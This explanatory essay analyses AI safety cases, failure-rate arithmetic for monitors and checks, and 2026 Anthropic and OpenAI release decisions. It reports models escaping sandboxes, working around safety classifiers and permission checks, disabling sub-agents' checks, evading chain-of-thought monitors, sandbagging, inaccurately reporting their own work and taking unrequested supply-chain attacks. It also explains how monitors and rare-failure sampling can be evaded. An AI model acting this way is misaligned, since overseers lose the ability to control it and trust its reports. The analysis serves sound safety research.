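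A developer can control $w$ by vetting customers. A company that uses a model only to summarise invoices sends a narrow range of inputs, and the developer can measure how far they differ from $D$. But each customer has a different distribution, so one failure rate won't apply to all of them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robot maker that wants a coding agent to write product code. They found that this customer would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in its own, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. If researchers could build a compact proof for a large model, it would suit this purpose well, because each customer could reweight the cases to match its own inputs.

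Public release removes the limit on $w$, since anyone can send any input. If the developer also publishes the weights, users can retrain the model and switch off its monitors, and nobody can withdraw it. Interpreting the original model can't establish what a modified version will do. The strongest argument for such a release is that the model lacks a dangerous capability and that retraining won't supply it. In its 2024 post, Anthropic calls lack of capability probably the cleanest argument that current models won't cause a catastrophe.

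With a fallback, failures get through only when the check misses them. If the model fails at rate $p$ and the check catches a fraction $d$ of its failures, the remaining failure rate is $p(1-d)$. If $p$ is one in a million, a model that gives a billion answers a day fails 1,000 times, and a check that catches 99% of failures lets ten through. A detector that caught only 19% of failures while flagging 1% of normal answers, as in the earlier calculation, would let 810 through and send 10 million normal answers to the fallback each day.

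The fallback might be a refusal, a human reviewer or a weaker model. ARC points out that filtering a model's outputs in a high-stakes situation could itself be catastrophic if no safe alternative exists. For example, a system steering a vehicle or managing a power grid may not be able to refuse to act.

Any of these claims can also go out of date after release, as users find new applications and attackers find new prompts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related criticism that work on alignment safety cases has paid too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life, and has mostly produced justifications for deployment after development is over. A developer could at least keep estimating $w$ and $\delta$ from real use and withdraw a claim once its premise failed.

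### How much assurance is enough?

Some argue that before developers build or deploy a system that could cause irreversible harm, they should have a high-assurance case, one that outsiders can check and that shows the risk is very low, perhaps a fraction of 1%. The best argument for this is that engineers improved many technologies by studying accidents, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no chance to correct the mistake. Small risks also add up across an industry. If ten developers each accept an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10%.

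High assurance also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Otherwise a company can treat the lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, even though a hidden objective might leave no evidence. Barrett and colleagues found that moving from everyday reliability to aviation's level takes far more rigour and evidence. They also want decision-makers to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument they rely on. That requirement would be awkward for ARC's approach, because ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations. A decision-maker would have to understand why the estimator deserves trust without following how it reached a particular estimate.

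Others argue that imperfect evidence is worth using because it lowers the risk. Buhl and colleagues think that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes a similar approach to safeguards. It relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when the model's alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. If three checks each miss half the hidden objectives and their misses are independent, together they miss only one in eight. A developer who rejected all three because none was good enough would take a much larger risk.

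The strength of this argument depends on how independent the checks are. Suppose that each check still misses half of hidden objectives, but that 10% of hidden objectives escape every check, for example because the model recognises when it is being tested and its features don't correspond to any human concept. Three checks together then miss about 18%, and ten miss just over 10%, whereas ten independent checks would miss only about one in 1,000. A reviewer who initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10% can't lower that estimate below about 1.1%, however many of these checks the model passes.

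Because of this limit, partly independent evidence can justify an internal trial but not, on its own, a decision with irreversible consequences. The limit also suggests spending effort on checks that fail for different reasons, since even a mediocre one lowers the limit, while improving an existing check may not. Neel Nanda uses the same reasoning to argue for keeping interpretability as one safeguard among several. But if the model organisms that researchers use to validate different checks all resemble one another, the checks may share a blind spot that no experiment has revealed.

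Sceptics expect that companies won't make high-assurance cases in time, whether or not they should. Suppose AI systems that outperform top human experts at nearly all intellectual work arrive within about four years. A convincing case would have to show that a hostile state couldn't steal the weights, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. It would also have to address the chance that the model is scheming, meaning it hides its aims and behaves well to gain power later.

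Even favourable evidence might not reduce the estimated chance of scheming by enough. If tests, model organisms and the model's design all look reassuring, a reviewer might still put the probability of scheming at 3%. To reach a total risk of 0.25%, the developer would need another argument that cuts the risk twelvefold, such as a demonstration that its monitors would stop a scheming model from doing serious harm. Such demonstrations depend on assumptions that are hard to check quickly. Fully explaining a large network would help, but sceptics consider this very unlikely in so short a time. Simpler methods that read a model's activations might work, but it would be hard to gain confidence in them without test models that resemble a model that is really scheming.

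Sceptics also doubt that a company would stop if it couldn't make the case. A pause long enough to solve these problems might last for years, and the company would lose its place at the frontier. Its leaders could reason that a careful developer does more good by staying in the lead, where it can use its models for safety research and influence its rivals. Some sceptics accept this reasoning. They would put more effort into lowering the risk at modest cost and into tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, since governments and other companies might act on it.

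Recent events offer some evidence for both sides. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic's revised policy abandons its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused training in September 2026. A company will evidently accept a delay of weeks for safety. Sceptics predict that none will accept a delay of years on its own. OpenAI's call for common standards, so that companies that take more time don't lose out to faster rivals, is consistent with that prediction.

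## What developers' decisions rested on in 2026

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made several decisions to continue after pausing for safety, and published some of their reasons. The fullest account is usually the system card, a report on the developer's tests that is released with a model.

| Decision | Main claim behind it | Estimate, bound or evidence of absence |
|---|---|---|
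| OpenAI restarts its largest paused training run (28 August) | New safety and security requirements are in place | None, because the claim is about the controls |
| Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low" | An observed rate below 0.01% for some misbehaviour; no deliberate deception found |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | It behaves better than the previous model | About half as many serious flags as the previous model |
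| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) | It has the best score yet on a behavioural audit, and the risk is still "low" | An audit score |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | It failed tests of honesty and of staying within its task | None needed, because the tests found failures |
| Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | The risk is "low" | A rate of 3.1% in one set of test scenarios |

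All the numbers in the table come from observed behaviour. None is a proven bound or an estimate deduced from a model's weights.

### Anthropic's rating in words

Anthropic uses words to rate the risk that a misaligned model will contribute to a catastrophe. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable model for general use.

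The rating for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, was "low". Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted customers, while Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity, is available to anyone. Three weeks later, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) kept the rating at "low".

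Like a heuristic argument, the rating was open to revision, and it rose from "very low" to "low" after new information came in. Without numbers, an outsider can't tell how large the change was. It could mean a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or from 1% to 2%. Anthropic still released the model.

The rating comes from a long argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August. It resembles a safety case and has eight main claims, most of them with a grade in words. One is that unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons, and grades how unlikely each one makes such misalignment:

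- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The particular training that produced these models makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The alignment assessment, which examines the models themselves, makes it "unlikely".

Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that a reviewer would reach each figure by starting from even odds and considering that reason alone. The odds of misalignment are then 0.25 for each "unlikely" and 0.54 for each "somewhat unlikely". If the reasons are independent, the reviewer can multiply the odds:

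$$0.25 \times 0.54 \times 0.54 \times 0.25 \approx 0.018.$$

This is a probability of just under 2%. But the reasons may share a weakness. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably also came from tests, so a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would undermine both that confidence and the alignment assessment. If the four reasons overlapped completely, the probability would stay at 20%, more than ten times as high.

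Only the last reason depends on examining the models in question. The others concern how such models usually turn out, so they resemble the prior probability in the earlier calculation about clean audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) similarly separated prior expectations from the alignment assessment. It based those expectations partly on the difficulty of making coherently or subtly misaligned models, even for research.

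The August argument also covers the possibility that these claims are wrong. Anthropic thinks that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", but its argument for this is no more than a page long. It discusses misalignment that it already knows about, or that appears only in some contexts, at much greater length, and it treats reversible and irreversible harms separately. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

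### How Anthropic used evidence from inside the models

In the 49-page alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, analyses of the model's internals take up about four pages. They appear under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", next to a discussion of whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Monitoring the model's features was the main barrier against sabotage in Anthropic's 2024 sketch, whereas the 2026 assessment uses analyses of internals mainly to judge whether the model's behaviour in tests can be trusted.

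According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company lists interpretability research among its sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

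One test shows how much the suspicion could matter. Anthropic put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
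| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios out of 1,800, which could easily be chance. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large for that. Part of it could still reflect better recognition of tests. Suppose a model recognises a fraction $s$ of the scenarios as tests and never escapes in those. If its measured rate is 3.1%, its rate when it doesn't suspect a test is

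$$\frac{3.1\%}{1-s}.$$

If $s$ is one half, the rate is 6.2%, and if $s$ is 90%, it is 31%. Counting how often the model mentions its suspicion gives only a lower limit on $s$, because the model may have suspicions it doesn't write down. Reliably reading from its activations whether it thinks a scenario is a test would give a better estimate. This is a much more modest goal for interpretability than proving that a hidden objective is absent, and it would make the behavioural evidence stronger.

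Even with $s$ equal to zero, 3.1% would not be Mythos 5.2's sandbox escape rate in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the scenarios to provoke escapes and most real tasks don't require one. The test is better for comparing models than for forecasting how often they will escape.

### Failures in monitored use

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models on real inputs. It found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic says these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

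This is the closest figure to a tail probability in the system card's summary. At a million completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 such actions a day. The rate includes only the actions the monitor caught, so if the monitor catches half of them, the true rate is twice as high. Outside customers also make different requests than Anthropic's staff, so the rate needs the same adjustment for a change in $D$ as any other rate.

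The monitoring found no sandbagging, no overtly malicious action and no long-running attempt to deceive or evade oversight. As with a clean audit, the value of this result depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch such behavior. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

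Anthropic also tests whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely, because this ability could undermine any claim that depends on sampling. A model that could limit its misbehaviour to one occasion in a million would have a 99.8% chance of getting through 1,800 scenarios without a failure, but it would still misbehave during a week of heavy use.

Some evidence came by accident, as when an external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In October, it published a report, listed on its *Alignment* page, with examples of unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Such examples can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often.

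### The audit of Opus 5.5 and its outside testers

Anthropic's public argument for Opus 5.5 rested mainly on its automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best score of any model so far and says the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to the audit, but it says the testing still has limits.

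A customer can use an average over thousands of scenarios to choose between two models, but not to estimate the chance of the worst outcome. Rare outcomes barely affect the average, just as an autoencoder's average score barely changes when it misses a rare mechanism. A model could therefore improve on average while becoming worse in one kind of situation. Opus 5.5 did this on a related set of tests. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison.

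Anthropic's announcement also names two outside organisations that tested the model before release. One was METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not attempt to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic was complying with its own policy. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. The test is useful independent evidence about the model's abilities, but it supports the "low" rating for misalignment only by suggesting what a misaligned model could do.

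### Two failure rates for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) justifies the release mostly by comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

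The overview gives the ratio but not the counts, so the ratio is hard to interpret. If Sol had ten flags and Astra had five, the difference could be due to chance, but if they had 1,000 and 500, it could not. Even with no flags, 54,000 tasks can't show that a behaviour occurs less often than about once in 18,000 tasks, by the $3/n$ rule.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model before its public release and got a result in the opposite direction. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, it counted how often a model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway.

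Astra had half as many serious flags as Sol on tasks from OpenAI's staff, but more than four times as many attacks on the institute's tasks. Both results can be true. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, the two tests count different failures, and Astra may sometimes have recognised that it was in a simulation. The main difference is that tasks from OpenAI's staff rarely offer an opportunity to attack anyone, while the institute's tasks offered many. Anyone who calls one model safer than another has to state the input distribution, because changing it can reverse the answer.

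### Less visible reasoning

Models like Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering, and OpenAI uses monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra controls the contents of this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations undetected, and it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected too. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

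OpenAI argues that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. On this account, Astra is better able to hide misbehaviour but less inclined to misbehave. However, the evidence about its inclinations may depend on the monitors. If a monitor that reads the reasoning caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole improvement, but OpenAI can't rule it out from a halving of flags without knowing how the detection rate changed.

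OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought. It therefore needs the kind of claims that ARC and interpretability researchers are trying to make possible. For now, it has increased its monitoring, which now covers all external use of Astra that involves tools.

OpenAI (2026) also updated some of the alignment evaluations after the release. On 22 September, it noted the change in Astra's system card and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. The evidence for the decision on 3 September was therefore provisional.

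### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

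This decision did not require an estimate of rare failures, because the failures that led to it appeared in ordinary testing. A developer needs much less evidence to refuse a release than to justify one.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also improved in one way, becoming less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. Training that rewards persistence may therefore have caused some of the failures, though OpenAI hasn't yet established the cause.

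OpenAI plans to keep the same base model for future versions, investigate the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If OpenAI trains the next version on situations like those in its tests, a good score could mean that the model now reports its work honestly, or that it has learned what the tests measure. The two would generalise differently outside the tests. Telling them apart requires either new tests unlike the training or an explanation of the mechanism that produced the dishonest reports.

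### Decisions that rested on controls

Some decisions depended more on safeguards than on predictions of a model's behavior. In August, OpenAI paused a large reinforcement learning run while it introduced new safety and security requirements. It restarted the run on 28 August, once these were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Its measures for models like Astra include stricter isolation, monitoring of everything an agent does, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it.

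A single counterexample can disprove a claim that controls will hold, just as it can disprove a claim about every input. Within a month of the restart, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped that training run and paused similar work with its most capable models.

Controls against misuse are easier to test, because testers can send the forbidden requests themselves. OpenAI added classifiers that read the activations of GPT-5.6 for signs of cyberattacks, and these form one layer of the defences that Astra inherited. This is one of the few cases in which a signal from inside a model directly affects what users can do. But such a classifier only has to recognise a type of request, so it doesn't support any claim about the model's own aims.

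When Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks a request, the request falls back to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, so the robustness claim depends on separate tests of how many attacks get through. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards).

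### What policies and laws ask for

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to evaluate its models regularly against risk thresholds and publish the findings. The thresholds concern abilities, and Anthropic is willing to use numbers for them. For Opus 5.5, it checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work and found that it hadn't. Behavioural tests are well suited to questions about abilities, provided the model isn't deliberately underperforming. The alignment rating has no comparable figure.

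A developer that sets its own thresholds can change them, which can make a model easier to clear without any new evidence about it. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model would cross it by significantly helping people who wanted to make such weapons, but now it has to be able to stand in for scarce human experts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a weakening, since the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. He also objects that the system card described the change as a clarification, when the policy itself called it a revision. Anthropic later judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the new threshold.

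Governments have started to require documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight. Neither the California act nor the European code sets a maximum failure rate. The European code accepts risk estimates in words as well as in numbers, so a developer can give a rating such as "low".
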